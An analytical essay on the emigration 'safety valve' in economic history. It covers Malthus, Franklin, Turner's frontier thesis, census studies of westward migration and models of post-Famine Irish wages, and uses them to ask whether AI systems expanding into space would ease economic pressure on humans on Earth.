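# The Frontier as Safety Valve: Emigration, Displacement and Whether AI Expansion into Space Would Spare Humans on Earth

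## How departure can relieve those who stay, and when it does not

In economic history, the safety valve is the claim that when people can leave a crowded place, pressure eases on those who stay. *Convergence in the Age of Mass Migration* (Taylor and Williamson, 1994) recounts that in the early 1880s the economist Knut Wicksell argued that emigration would cure pauperism in rural Sweden, which had too many labourers for its land. The American historian Frederick Jackson Turner similarly argued that open land in the West improved conditions for workers in the East. Settlers who took this land also dispossessed the peoples already living on it.

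Suppose that AI systems multiply until they compete with humans for land, energy and minerals, and that some of them also spread into space with their industry. Humans might then be like the Europeans who stayed home while others emigrated, or like the peoples already living where the emigrants settled. Writers on AI already use the second comparison. AXRP's podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) discusses the claim that AIs with their own property rights would not rob or kill humans, because doing so would undermine a system valuable to them. One case it considers is that of British settlers and the Tasmanians. To choose between the comparisons, one needs to know how emigration could help those who stay.

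### Land, labour and rent

In the simplest account, a farming district has a fixed amount of land. As workers arrive, each has less land to work with, and each new arrival adds less to the harvest than the one before. Employers pay no worker more than the newest one adds, so wages fall. Rents rise because more people want the same fields. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes the whole pre-industrial economy in terms of this population pressure, with people multiplying until the last worker produced only enough to live on, and with land as the most valuable thing to own.

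Departure runs the process backwards. To see by how much, suppose that

output = land^(1/3) × labour^(2/3).

The exponents mean that 1% more workers raise output by about two-thirds of 1%. If markets pay workers and landowners what the last worker and the last acre add to the harvest, workers get two-thirds of it and landowners one-third. The wage is then 2/3 × (land/labour)^(1/3), and the rent per acre is 1/3 × (labour/land)^(2/3). Suppose a third of the workers leave a district where 900 workers on 900 acres harvest 900 tonnes of grain.

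| | Before | After 300 leave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 900 | 600 | −33% |
| Harvest (tonnes) | 900 | 687 | −24% |
| Wage per worker (tonnes) | 0.67 | 0.76 | +14% |
| Rent per acre (tonnes) | 0.33 | 0.25 | −24% |

The 600 remaining workers gain about 58 tonnes between them, and the landowners lose about 71. Those who stay are slightly worse off as a group, because the workers who left had produced a little more than their wages and the landowners had kept the surplus. The apparent relief is mostly a transfer from landowners to workers, so whether departure helps those who stay depends on how they make their living. A family that farms its own land with its own labour is barely affected.

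The same reasoning applies when the extra workers are machines. In Korinek's stylised economy after human-level AI, AIs and robots are perfect substitutes for human workers, and people can build more of every input that matters, so no fixed factor limits output. Korinek's paper with Donghyun Suh, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), adds a fixed factor, because land, space and minerals do not multiply, and wages then start to fall at a lower level of automation than they otherwise would. In such an economy, a growing AI population would push down human wages much as a large influx of immigrants would, and the departure of AIs would ease the pressure. Humans who live on land rents, if they still own the land, would instead gain when AIs bid for it and lose when the AIs left.

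### Replacement

A wage gain of this kind lasts only while the emigrants' places stay empty. Extra births or new arrivals may fill them, which is known as replacement. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870, sets out the usual equations, which make replacement almost automatic. The wage falls as population grows. When the wage rises, the birth rate rises, because people who can afford a family marry and have children, and the death rate falls. Each year's births and deaths then determine the next year's population. In these equations, a sudden departure raises the wage, which leads to more births and fewer deaths, and the growing population then lowers the wage again.

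Suppose the population remaining in the 900-acre district grows by 1% a year. After about 40 years it is back at 900 workers (1.01 to the power of 41 is roughly 1.5), the wage is back at 0.67 tonnes, and the gain from emigration is gone. At 2% growth, this takes about 20 years.

A steady stream of emigrants relieves those who stay better than a single exodus does, but the population at home falls only when the yearly rate of emigration exceeds the yearly surplus of births over deaths. If births outrun deaths by 10 per thousand and 4 per thousand leave, the population still grows by 6 per thousand and pressure still builds, only more slowly. Most of nineteenth-century Europe was in this position. Taylor and Williamson put emigration at some 50 million people in the century before 1913, while Europe's population rose from about 192 million in 1800 to about 423 million in 1900. Averaged over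 the century, fewer than 2 people per thousand left each year, while the population that remained grew by about 8 per thousand. Ireland was the main exception. It lost about 10 people per thousand each year between 1870 and 1910, the heaviest loss among the 17 countries in Taylor and Williamson's data, and its population shrank.

Franklin thought that a population could fully replace its emigrants. In *Observations Concerning the Increase of Mankind, Peopling of Countries, Etc* (1751), he estimated that scarcely 80,000 English people had crossed to North America and that they had become more than a million, yet there was perhaps "not one the fewer in Britain". He compared a nation to a polyp: "take away a limb, its place is soon supplied". He meant this as good news for the empire, which had gained a second people without shrinking the first. But it also meant that an English labourer could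 not count on his neighbour's departure to raise his wage. Franklin did note one benefit to those who stayed, which was that the colonists bought British manufactures and so created work at home. The simple model leaves out this benefit, which does not depend on the emigrants' places staying empty.

AIs could replace those who leave far faster than people can. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers the moral claims of digital minds that could be mass-produced. According to a forum post, *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, they expect such minds to greatly outnumber humans eventually, because making an AI takes much less time than raising a child. Departures would have to be very large to keep pace with that growth. If the number of AIs on Earth doubled every year and a third of them left for space in January, the number on Earth would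 be back to its original level by August.

### Malthus's doubts

Thomas Robert Malthus gave the classic account of population pressure in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, first published in 1798. In a chapter on emigration in the later editions, he calls emigration "a slight palliative" for a crowded country, though he grants that it looks like the obvious remedy.

He did not doubt the mechanism. If Britain suddenly acquired a tract of rich land as large as itself and let it out in small farms, he wrote, the improvement in the condition of the common people would be "sudden and striking", and the rich would complain endlessly about the price of labour. As in the wage-and-rent example, workers gain and the rich lose.

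His doubts concerned scale and time. Founding a colony is expensive and often fatal. He cites the failed settlements in Virginia and the French attempt to settle Guiana, where 12,000 men landed in the rainy season and 2,000 came home. The people in most distress cannot pay for the passage or for food until the first harvest, so they cannot found a colony unless a government or a richer adventurer takes them. Many would still not go, because they are attached to their parents and their parish and cannot check what a shipping agent with an interest in deceiving them says about wages overseas.

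Malthus also calculates what would happen if every obstacle were removed, with no check on births and every government paying for passages. He takes the population of Europe without Russia as 100 million and finds that in a century it would have 1,100 million more people than it could feed. This follows if the population doubles every 25 years, reaching 1,600 million, while harvests rise fast enough to feed 500 million. Together with the colonies' own increase, the surplus would be more than double his figure for the world's population. Land could not be cleared and ploughed fast enough for so many people. He concludes that emigration was still thought of as a cure only because it had never been fully tried.

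Malthus still thought emigration useful as a "partial and temporary expedient". He had in mind a boom of ten or twelve years that encourages large families and then stops, so that young workers go on entering the labour market for years after the demand for them has gone. Britain was in that state in 1816 and 1817, after the Napoleonic Wars, and he called emigration the only real relief there.

Modern work supports part of this and undercuts the rest. In *The Invisible Cliff*, Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder (2014) modelled a farming population that settles new land. It has a period of surplus, sometimes a long one, then passes quickly through rising hunger into permanent scarcity. A larger frontier prolongs the surplus but not the transition. However, the model assumes natural fertility, which actual societies moved away from. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the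 Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a historian of Rome grants that Malthus's conclusion follows from his premises but argues that the premises failed: birth rates fell as countries grew richer, new techniques kept arriving before societies reached the limits of their food supply, and world population will probably peak this century at a number that farmers can already feed.

Replacement is therefore a tendency that people can escape, and most eventually did, but AIs might not. Human families got smaller as parents became richer and better educated, and that history gives an AI or its owners no reason to stop making copies while another copy still earns enough to cover its electricity.

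### Compared with what?

Rising wages in a country that people are leaving are weak evidence that the departures raised them, because wages also rise for other reasons, such as better machines and more capital. On the index that Taylor and Williamson use, French real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose from 50 in 1870 to 71 in 1910, although France had almost no net migration in those forty years. Wages also affect migration. Between 1870 and 1913, the places that gained migrants tended to have high and rising wages because migrants went where the pay was good, and a reader could wrongly conclude from the figures that immigration raises wages.

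The effect of emigration on those who stay can be measured against a counterfactual, an estimate of what wages and rents would have been had nobody left. Taylor and Williamson return the migrants to their home countries' workforces, remove them from those of the receiving countries, and recalculate wages with technology, capital and prices unchanged. They warn that holding these fixed may exaggerate the effect. If investors send their money after the emigrants, for instance, workers at home have less capital to work with and lose part of the wage gain.

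Whether replacement has wiped out a gain also depends on what would have happened had nobody left. In the district of 900 acres, the wage was back at its old level after about 40 years of 1% growth. Had nobody left and the population grown at the same rate, there would have been about 1,350 workers, and their wage would have been roughly 13% below the old level. Compared with that lower wage, the departure still left labourers earning 14% more. Only *extra* births or arrivals, ones that would not have occurred without the departure, close the gap. When Franklin wrote that Britain had not one person fewer, he was claiming that such extra births or arrivals had replaced everyone who left, but he had no way of checking it.

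### The people already there

The arithmetic so far covers only those who leave and those who stay. Few dispute that the emigrants as a group gained, and the debate has been about the effect on those who stayed. The formula omits the prior occupants, the people already living where the settlers arrived, and counts their land only as acreage.

Franklin wrote that Europeans had found America "as fully settled as it well could be by hunters", who had large tracts and so were "easily prevailed on" to part with some. He also noticed that labour in Pennsylvania was no cheaper than it had been thirty years before, although thousands of workers had arrived, because any of them could soon save enough to buy a farm. The colonists' supply of land could keep growing as long as Indians kept losing theirs. Malthus thought that the peoples whom the Spanish destroyed in Mexico and Peru had been better than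 their conquerors. According to ACOUP, farmers spread across the globe over thousands of years by displacing sparser populations, often violently. The same emigration could thus raise wages in one place and dispossess people in another.

If AIs left for the Moon or the asteroids, where nobody lives, humans would be those who stay. But the AIs would first have multiplied on Earth, where humans are also the prior occupants. A European labourer of the 1880s was only among those who stayed, because the emigrants were his own kin and the land they wanted was overseas.

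## Free land in the American West and the wages of eastern workers

A worker in New York or Boston who was unhappy with his wages could, in principle, move west within his own country, to land that the federal government sold cheaply and later gave away, although American Indian nations were living on much of it. Americans have argued for more than a century about whether this land raised wages in eastern cities, and they have often confused two claims. The direct safety valve claim is that city workers themselves went west, leaving fewer people to compete for city jobs. The indirect safety valve claim is that westward migration by anyone kept city wages higher than they would have been, even if the migrants were farmers' sons who had never worked in a city.

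### Cheap land as relief

Franklin had noticed in 1751 that labour stayed expensive in Pennsylvania because workers could soon buy farms. In the 1840s land reformers based a programme on this observation. George Henry Evans, a New York printer who edited labour newspapers, wanted the government to give public land to people who would farm it. Horace Greeley, who edited the *New-York Tribune*, told the unemployed to go west. The reformers expected that as some workers left for farms, the rest could ask for better pay. Some employers opposed free land because they also expected it to leave them short of workers. The safety-valve theory is named after the valve on a steam engine that lets out steam before the pressure bursts the boiler, and people applied it to political unrest as well as to unemployment.

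Congress passed the Homestead Act in 1862. A settler paid a small fee, claimed up to 160 acres of public land, and owned them after living there and farming for five years. The Act was incomplete relief for poor workers in eastern cities because it gave them land but no train fare, oxen, plough or food to last until the first harvest. Malthus had raised the same difficulty about colonies.

Homesteaders also had rivals for the land. *The Closing Gates of Democracy* (Wrobel, 1991) collects complaints from the 1870s and 1880s about how much had gone to railway companies, foreign syndicates and large landowners. In 1871 the reformer Henry George estimated that 450 million tillable acres of public land remained, while the population was growing by 24% a decade. He predicted that within a generation people would be astonished at how recklessly the country had squandered the rest. The economist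 Edward Peters calculated that the number of farms larger than 1,000 acres had grown from 3,720 in 1870 to 28,578 in 1880. Much of the remaining land was also too dry. John Wesley Powell, who had explored the region for the government, warned in 1878 that settlers could not make a living there on medium-sized farms. Congress went on applying the homestead rule to the semi-arid West, and settlers kept arriving until a long drought began in 1887.

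In 1875 the Prussian-born journalist Charles Nordhoff called cheap land "an important safety-valve" for the discontent of people without capital, though he guessed that perhaps one poor labourer in a thousand had taken any. He thought the others were still more content because knowing they could leave made them feel they had chosen their situation. George made a similar point in 1880, writing that the public land had given hope to city people who had never thought of moving there.

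If Nordhoff's guess was right, the departures barely raised wages. In the farming district with the 900 workers, losing one worker in a thousand raises the wage by about 0.03%. The option of leaving could still have raised or lowered wages. An employer might pay more if he feared that his workers would leave, but a labourer who regards his job as a choice also has less reason to strike for a better one. Anna Rochester, a Marxist writer of the 1930s, listed the unsettled West as the cause of the late development of American unions, as Kesselman (1968) recounts in *The Frontier Thesis and the Great Depression*, so on her view it helped employers at least as much as workers.

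### Turner's claim

Frederick Jackson Turner read *The Significance of the Frontier in American History* (Turner, 1893) to the American Historical Association in Chicago in July 1893, three years after the census showed that the country no longer had an unbroken frontier line. He wrote little about wages in it. He came closest in a remark about politics: "So long as free land exists, the opportunity for a competency exists". A competency meant enough property to live on independently, and he thought that men who had it would also gain political power. Near the end he called each new frontier "a gate of escape from the bondage of the past".

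Ten years later he made the point about wages, writing that whenever capital "tended to press upon labor" in the East, workers could escape to the frontier, and that "men would not accept inferior wages" while western land was theirs for the taking. This is mostly the direct safety valve in the form of a threat, since workers could refuse bad pay because they had somewhere else to go. The claim is stronger than that of Nordhoff, who thought the chance to leave made workers more contented, and it fails if employers knew that their workers could not afford to go.

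The safety valve was a small part of what Turner believed about the frontier. He mainly argued that the frontier had made Americans democratic, individualistic, practical and restless. He also thought it had mixed immigrants from different countries into one people and strengthened the national government, which had to distribute the land and help settlers get their goods to market. New western states entered the Union with broad voting rights, and the older states had to follow. Turner also blamed the frontier for corruption in public office, lax business ethics and bad paper money.

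One can reject nearly all of this and still accept that the frontier acted as a safety valve for wages, or the reverse. Tattersall (1958), in *The Turner Thesis in the Light of Recent Research in Economic History*, reports the objection that the American South and Latin America also had frontiers and did not become democratic. This counts against the claim about democracy but not the one about wages. The best-known modern test also concerns character rather than eastern wages. Broadstreet's *On the Frontier Thesis* describes a paper by the economists Samuel Bazzi, Martin Fiszbein and Mesay Gebresilasse, who counted how many years each county spent on the frontier between 1790 and 1890. In counties with more years, parents gave their children more unusual names, which the economists use as a sign of individualism, and people today are more in favor of cutting welfare and more likely to vote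 Republican. Some of this arose because individualistic people chose to go to the frontier, and some because living there changed them.

The wage claim became politically important during the Depression. Kesselman quotes Curtis Nettels, a former student of Turner's, who wrote in 1934 that the frontier had been an "automatic adjuster" and that something now had to take its place. The Texas historian Walter Prescott Webb argued in 1937 that public land had in effect been a form of relief, and that Franklin Roosevelt's government was only replacing it with new forms. *Economic Validity of the Safety-Valve Doctrine* (1941) lists Roosevelt, his vice-president Henry Wallace and his adviser Rexford Tugwell among those who used the loss of the safety valve to justify economic legislation. Kesselman complains that the historians reasoned about their own time from a theory they had not bothered to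 test.

### The critics

Other scholars began to test the safety-valve theory, starting with Carter Goodrich and Sol Davison in articles published in 1935 and 1936. *Migration to the Frontier in Mid-Nineteenth Century America* (Ferrie 1997) describes how they searched western newspapers for the names of people who had come from a handful of New England cities, to see how many had been wage earners. They concluded that urban labourers were too small a part of the westward movement to detect.

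The weakness of this method is that a local newspaper was more likely to mention a new lawyer or storekeeper than a new farmhand. Goodrich and Davison knew that the census would be a better source, since it recorded each person's name, place and occupation every ten years. But using it would have meant copying out the names of individual wage earners from one census and looking for them "in the haystacks of succeeding enumerations", which in 1935 they thought impossible.

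Murray Kane argued in 1936 that few labourers would have gone because they were too poor to save for the move and did not know how to farm. Clarence Danhof added in 1941 that even a labourer who reached the West needed much more money than the price of the land to start a farm. He had to break the soil, put up fences and a house, buy animals and tools, and feed a family in the meantime. Danhof had calculated these costs for the 1850s, and with them included, western land no longer looked cheap. If Kane and Danhof were right, employers also had little reason to fear a labourer's threat to go west, because he could not afford to start a farm.

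Ferrie thinks these objections are weaker than they seem. Many common labourers saved substantial amounts, in savings accounts or in the value of their homes. A man could also rent a farm instead of buying one, and in four counties of Iowa and Illinois, between 15% and 24% of farmers were tenants. As for skill, many city people had grown up on farms or had parents who did, which even Fred Shannon, the harshest critic, conceded.

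In 1936 Shannon had disputed the idea that the Homestead Act drew off surplus labour. His 1945 paper "A Post Mortem on the Labor-Safety-Valve Theory" estimated that at least twenty farm people moved to town for every industrial worker who moved to the land, so migration was adding to the urban population that the frontier was supposed to relieve. Shannon declared the theory dead, and for more than a decade most historians considered the question settled.

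Shannon's comparison is strong evidence against the direct safety valve. If one worker left the cities for every twenty who arrived, the departures cannot have raised city wages much. But the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without the West, which depends on where the settlers of Iowa and Kansas would have gone instead.

### Higher wages, whoever moved

In *Sequential Growth, the Labor-Safety-Valve Doctrine and the Development of American Unionism* (1959), the economists George Murphy and Arnold Zellner argued that critics of the safety valve had lost sight of what Turner originally meant. On their reading, the advancing frontier kept adding what they called a "slab" of resources to the American economy, and workers benefited from the larger economy whether or not they ever moved. Ellen von Nardroff defended the safety valve along similar lines in 1962.

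If a farmer's son in Ohio goes to Iowa instead of looking for work in Pittsburgh, employers in Pittsburgh have one applicant fewer and have to pay slightly more to fill their mills, although nobody has left Pittsburgh. If a man from Vermont then takes his place on the Ohio farm instead of going to Boston, employers in Boston have one applicant fewer too. Ferrie concludes more generally that westward movement, whoever moved, must have kept urban wages in the East higher than they would otherwise have been, unless the markets for both labour and goods were completely separate between regions and between kinds of work.

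Suppose a city has 40,000 workers. Each year 2,000 people arrive from farms and 100 leave to take up farming, which is Shannon's ratio of twenty to one. Another 1,000 farm people who would otherwise have come to the city settle in the West each year. Wages respond to the number of workers as they did in the farming district, and the city's land and capital do not change.

| After ten years | With the West open | With no West |
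|---|---|---|
| Workers in the city | 59,000 | 70,000 |
| Change in the wage | −12% | −17% |

Wages fall with or without the West, and a historian who looked only at the city's records would see crowding, falling pay and hardly anyone leaving for a farm. Yet workers in the city earn about 6% more than they would have without the West, and ten-elevenths of that relief comes from people who never came to the city. So Shannon could be entirely right about the numbers even if the indirect safety valve worked well.

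This is a good reason to expect *some* effect in the predicted direction, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be. The 6% in the example depends on my choice of 1,000 diverted farm people a year. With 100, it would be about 1%.

 

The argument also assumes that the settlers would have gone to the cities if they had not gone west. Some would have stayed and divided the family farm, so their move west relieved crowding in the countryside more than in the towns.

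Another is that the West sent nothing back that added to the crowding, but it sent grain. Cheap western wheat raised city workers' real wages even where it left their money wages alone, because they spent much of their pay on food. But it hurt eastern farmers. Turner himself described how competition from the prairies forced them either to go west or to farm their old land more intensively, and some who could do neither presumably went to the towns. The frontier may therefore have caused part of the movement from farm to city that Shannon counted. Tattersall agrees that opening new regions hurt eastern farming at first, but he judges the effect on the East as a whole "overwhelmingly favorable", because the West created so many opportunities for investment and helped eastern manufacturing grow.

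Immigration is a larger problem for the example, which assumes that the country would have had the same number of people without the West. Land helped draw Europeans across the Atlantic, and many immigrants took jobs in eastern cities. If the open West attracted an extra 1,100 immigrants a year to the invented city, they would replace workers who had left and cancel the whole gain. Immigrants who went straight to Wisconsin or Minnesota would not have had this effect.

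Capital moved west too, and the evidence on how this affected eastern workers is mixed. Winpenny, in *With an Eye to Better Outcomes*, argues that opening the grain belt beyond the Mississippi diverted both capital and labour from industry and led to too much grain. He means this as a criticism, but the diversion of labour is the indirect safety valve seen from the factory owner's side. The diversion of capital, however, would hurt eastern workers. But the West also attracted money that might not otherwise have come to America. Tattersall describes how foreign investors paid for much of the transport system and kept the western booms going after American banks had started them.

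Finally, the frontier's resources matter. Murphy and Zellner contrast the American frontier with the Russian one, whose advance generally did not open up regions suited to so many kinds of production. A frontier with good soil, timber, coal and iron does more for the people who stay behind than an equally large one that can support only a few herders.

The indirect argument is the more useful of the two for thinking about AIs because it doesn't depend on which AIs leave Earth, only on chips, energy and investment going to space instead of competing with humans here. But a settler who left for Iowa could no longer work in a Boston mill, while an AI in orbit could still do office work for a Boston firm, sending the results back by radio. Its departure would free some land and electricity on Earth without removing it from the market for that work.

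### Following 4,938 men from one census to the next

By the 1990s, researchers could trace individual men from one census to the next. Ferrie started from a computerised sample of the 1850 census and looked for the same men in the handwritten schedules of 1860. He found 4,938 of them, and for each he knew where the man lived in both years, his occupation, and how much real estate he owned. He drew the edge of the frontier at 90 degrees west, a line that runs through western Illinois and Wisconsin, and got similar results with other definitions.

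A 1989 study of linked census records by Richard Steckel seemed to confirm the critics' view. Only 9.5% of his migrants to the frontier had lived outside rural places, compared with 21.5% of the free population outside the West. But Steckel had started with heads of households in 1860 and traced them back, which favoured men who were already settled in 1850. His sample therefore underrepresented young men, who move most. Fewer than 4% of the men in it were under 25 in 1850, compared with 46% in Ferrie's sample and a true share of 47%.

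Even so, Ferrie found that city people were under-represented among the men who moved to the frontier. Men from urban places made up 33% of the sample but 24% of those who moved. Among labourers the gap was narrower, at 29% and 27%. "Urban" here covers any town that the census listed separately, including some with fewer than 2,500 people. Of the 358 men who moved to the frontier, only 45 came from places with 10,000 or more people.

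The exception was labourers from the largest places, who were disproportionately likely to go west. When Ferrie allowed for age, distance, family size and other influences, labourers in general were 2.9 percentage points less likely than craftsmen and white-collar workers to move to the frontier, but labourers from places of 10,000 or more were 2.7 points more likely. That difference is sizeable, since only 7.7% of all the men moved. The result fits the direct safety valve, because these workers had the most to escape from, but it rests on 24 men.

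Those who went west seem to have done well. Ferrie puts the gain in real estate wealth from moving at 45% over the decade, though an exact conversion from the logarithmic equation would be nearer 57%. The margin of error is wide enough to allow anything from under 10% to more than double. The 1850 census also did not record other kinds of wealth, which probably overstates the gain from moving, because a man who becomes a farmer puts his savings into land while a man who stays in the city may keep his in a bank or a workshop. *In Support of the Turner Hypothesis for the 19th Century American West* (2018) finds that nutrition on the Central Plains improved in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Both results concern the people who left, not the wages of those who stayed in the East.

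Comparing movers with stayers can mislead, because people who choose to move may differ from people who do not. Ferrie therefore used a model in which each man weighs his expected gains on the frontier against those at home, and estimated how the movers would have done if they had stayed and how the stayers would have done if they had moved. The movers come out below average in both places. Ferrie counts this in favour of the safety valve, since it suggests that the frontier was an outlet for men who were doing badly. The expected gain had a small effect on who went. An extra 50 percentage points of expected growth in wealth raised the chance of moving by 1.2 percentage points.

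In this model the special tendency of big-city labourers to go west disappears, with the estimate falling to −0.4 points (standard error 3.8). These are the same men as before, and they moved just as often, but the equation now includes each man's expected gain. The model predicts an unusually large gain for labourers from big places, roughly large enough to explain why more of them moved. On that reading they went because moving paid them better than it paid others, which is close to what Turner's supporters would say. But the large gain is itself estimated from the same 24 men. The model also needs some debatable assumptions, including that the share of males in a household affects how fast it grows richer but not whether it moves. That assumption would fail if, for example, a family went west because it had four sons, which is quite plausible.

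The last evidence is from the 1860s, when the Homestead Act took effect. Ferrie had a smaller sample for these years, 882 men, and compared city men who stayed in the East with those who moved to Iowa, the Pacific coast, Nevada or New Mexico. The sums are averages, and he did not adjust them for differences in prices.

| | Number of men | Real estate at start | Real estate at end |
|---|---|---|---|
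| 1850s, stayed in the East | 196 | $709 | $2,770 |
| 1850s, moved to the frontier | 20 | $30 | $680 |
| 1860s, stayed in the East | 283 | $2,432 | $4,340 |
| 1860s, moved to the frontier | 16 | $3,448 | $2,852 |

Those who moved west in the 1850s had almost nothing when they set out, which is evidence against Kane's view that poor men could not go. The movers of the 1860s were richer than the men they left behind, and they lost money. The share who moved fell from 9.3% in the 1850s to 5.4% in the 1860s. Taken at face value, these figures mean that free land became available just as the frontier stopped being a way out for poor city workers.

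Sixteen men are too few to establish that. A drop that large in the rate of moving would occur by chance about one time in twelve, and one or two rich men who had a bad decade could account for the losses. The two groups of stayers also came from different places, those of the 1850s from cities across the East and those of the 1860s from three counties in and around New York City. The Civil War disrupted migration for half of the 1860s, and by then settlers were reaching drier prairie. The figures do not support the hope that the Homestead Act would draw poor workers out of the eastern cities, but they are too weak to show that it failed.

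## Ireland after the Famine: wages, rents and half the people gone

Americans disputed whether enough workers had gone west to matter, but emigration from Ireland was undoubtedly large enough. The island's population fell from 8.2 million in 1841 to about 4.4 million in 1911. Between 1860 and 1913, farm labourers' real wages doubled, although Irish industry grew slowly. If emigration ever helped those who stayed, it should have done so in Ireland. But nearly half of the fall in population came in the decade of the Great Famine, and deaths accounted for much of that decade's loss.

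### What the Famine did

From 1845 a potato blight repeatedly destroyed the crop on which poor Irish families lived. About a million people died of hunger and disease, and Gomellini and Ó Gráda (2019), in *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Italy and Ireland*, estimate that about another million left for good. Ó Gráda (2018), in *The Next World and the New World*, describes Partry, a mountain parish in the west. In May 1849 its priest, Peter Ward, wrote that 1,900 people there had died and that more than 700 families were wandering about without food, clothing or shelter. His numbers are plausible, since the census counted 4,505 people in the parish in 1841 and 3,073 ten years later. So many families were homeless partly because landlords evicted tenants who could not pay their rent.

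Emigration helped fewer of the starving than it could have, because the government mostly refused to pay for passages and the poorest could not afford the fare. Malthus had raised this problem as an objection to emigration as a remedy, and in Ireland people died because of it. Richer counties had more emigrants for each death. Gomellini and Ó Gráda still think more people would have died if nobody had been able to leave.

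Many people at the time blamed overcrowding for the disaster. Ó Gráda and Alan Fernihough tested part of that claim by comparing 2,387 parishes on the eve of the Famine. Parishes with more people per acre of decent land were poorer, but only modestly. By their estimate, if the population had stayed at its level of about 1800, 5 million, 34.8% would have lived in the worst class of housing, rather than 36%. Geary and Stark (2004), in *Trends in real wages during the industrial revolution*, find that real wages rose before the Famine, though not for textile workers. The parish comparison probably understates the harm of crowding, and so the good that departures could do, because labourers from a crowded parish could look for work in the next one and lower wages there too.

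About 1.5 million people left Ireland between 1815 and the Famine, according to the economist Barrett, and more than four million followed between 1852 and 1921. O'Rourke (1994), in *Emigration and living standards in Ireland since the Famine*, concludes that the Famine did much to unleash this later emigration. It probably helped that many poor families now had a relative overseas who could send them the fare.

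Deaths reduce the number of workers just as emigration does, so a comparison starting in 1841 would mix the effect of Famine deaths on wages with that of emigration. The most careful estimates of emigration's effect on Irish wages start in 1851.

### Wages and workers after 1851

Boyer, Hatton and O'Rourke (1994), in *The Impact of Emigration on Real Wages in Ireland, 1850-1914*, compared the wages of Irish farm labourers, bricklayers' labourers, carpenters and fitters with British and American pay. Between 1860 and 1913, Irish farm wages rose from 61% to 75% of the British level, and unskilled building wages from 58% to 72%. Carpenters and fitters earned about 90% of the British wage throughout, because skilled men already moved back and forth across the Irish Sea for work.

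In their conclusion, Boyer and colleagues say that Ireland's population fell by 25% between 1851 and 1911. Their own growth rate, a loss of 0.661% a year for sixty years, gives 33%, and so do their population figures. The rural population fell most, by almost half, and the number of farm workers per farmer dropped from 2.3 to 1.3. Farmers who could not find workers switched from crops to livestock, which needs less labour.

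Boyer and colleagues first tried to measure the link directly, by comparing yearly farm wages with the number of men in the country from 1867 to 1913. A 1% fall in the number of men went with a wage rise of more than 3% in the long run. That is about ten times the response in the simple land-and-labour formula, and they do not trust its size, partly because the number of farm workers fell faster than the number of men. Farming also changed over those years, as farmers planted better varieties of potato, learned to spray their crops, and began using mechanical milk separators. So they asked instead what Ireland would have looked like in 1908 if nobody had left.

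### Putting the emigrants back

In 1911 about 1.88 million people born in Ireland were living abroad. Adding them to the population at home gives 6.26 million, but this leaves out children born abroad, and the United States alone had more than two million people of Irish parentage. Boyer and colleagues therefore started with the 1851 population and added births and subtracted deaths year by year, assuming no one emigrated. They estimated that Ireland would have had 9.77 million people by 1911, one and a half times as many as in 1851 and more than twice the actual number.

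That calculation assumes that people would have had just as many children if nobody had emigrated. But Cormac Ó Gráda had found that married couples in 1911 had more children in the counties that had earlier sent more people abroad, and he estimated from this that births had replaced somewhat less than half of those who left. A plausible explanation is that parents who expected some of their children to leave, and perhaps to send money home, had less reason to limit the size of the family. Boyer and colleagues rounded Ó Gráda's estimate to a half. When they subtracted half of each year's emigration rate from the birth rate and redid the calculation, they got 6.53 million people in 1911, almost exactly the number in 1851.

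So Ireland replaced perhaps half of the people it lost, not all of them as Franklin's polyp analogy implies, and even half may be an overestimate. Hatton and Williamson (1993), in *After the Famine*, found that large families were themselves a cause of high emigration, along with poverty and a shortage of smallholdings. If counties with big families sent more of their children abroad, then part of the link Ó Gráda found comes from births causing emigration, true replacement was smaller, and the higher of the two population figures is closer to the truth. But a much more crowded Ireland might have had fewer marriages or more deaths, which neither figure allows for.

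Whatever the exact rate, Ireland never replaced the people it lost. Unusually few Irish people married, although those who did had very many children, and the population kept falling until 1926, as Mokyr notes. According to the Economics Observatory, the island still has fewer people than in 1841.

### Ireland in 1908 with nobody gone

To estimate how extra people would have affected wages and rents, Boyer and colleagues built a model of the Irish economy in 1907–08. In the model, farms use labour, land, capital and imported fertiliser. Factories and services use labour, capital and some farm products, but no land. World markets set the price of food, so Irish farmers can sell more of it without driving the price down. Workers can move between country and town, but not freely enough to make farm and town wages equal. Supply must equal demand in each market, and each good must sell for what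 it costs to make. Solving these equations together gives the wages, rents and output for any number of workers.

They then increased the labour force by either 49%, to its 1851 size, or 123%, to one and a half times its 1851 size. They tested each increase twice, once with only the capital Ireland actually had in 1908, and once with foreign investors adding capital until it earned no more in Ireland than elsewhere.

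| Without emigration, compared with the real 1908 | Capital fixed, 49% more workers | Capital fixed, 123% more workers | Capital mobile, 49% more workers | Capital mobile, 123% more workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm wage | −16% | −29% | −6% | −11% |
| Non-farm wage | −19% | −34% | −6% | −11% |
| Income per head | −13% | −25% | −5% | −9% |
| Land rent | +50% | +120% | +39% | +96% |
| Return on capital | +38% | +83% | +2% | +3% |

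Emigration raised non-farm wages by 6% to 52% and lowered land rents by 28% to 55%, compared with what they would have been without it. Workers gained and landowners lost in every version, as the simple model predicts, but the size of the workers' gain depends heavily on what investors did.

### Why capital matters so much for wages and so little for rents

If Ireland has twice as many workers but no more ploughs, looms or buildings, each worker has half as much equipment and produces less, so wages fall. Because capital is scarce, its return rises, by 83% in the most crowded case. If investors are free to respond, they bring in more equipment until the return comes back down. Each worker then has nearly as much equipment as before, and wages recover most of their loss.

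The formula for the farming district can show this with one more ingredient. Suppose that

output = land^0.1 × capital^0.3 × labour^0.6.

The exponents are invented but not unreasonable for a country where farming is only part of the economy. If capital stays fixed, the wage is proportional to labour^(−0.4), and 123% more workers lower it by 27%. If capital grows as fast as output, the wage is proportional to labour^(−1/7), and the same increase in workers lowers it by 11%. The full model gives farm wages 29% and 11% lower, so most of the difference between the two cases comes from how capital responds.

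Investors can send equipment to Ireland but not land, so extra people push rents up whether or not capital arrives. Incoming capital raises rents by giving farmers more to work with on each acre, but it also lowers them by creating factory jobs that keep some of the extra workers off the land. With 123% more workers, the number working in farming triples if capital is fixed and roughly doubles if it is mobile. On balance, rents rise slightly less when capital is mobile, by 96% instead of 120%.

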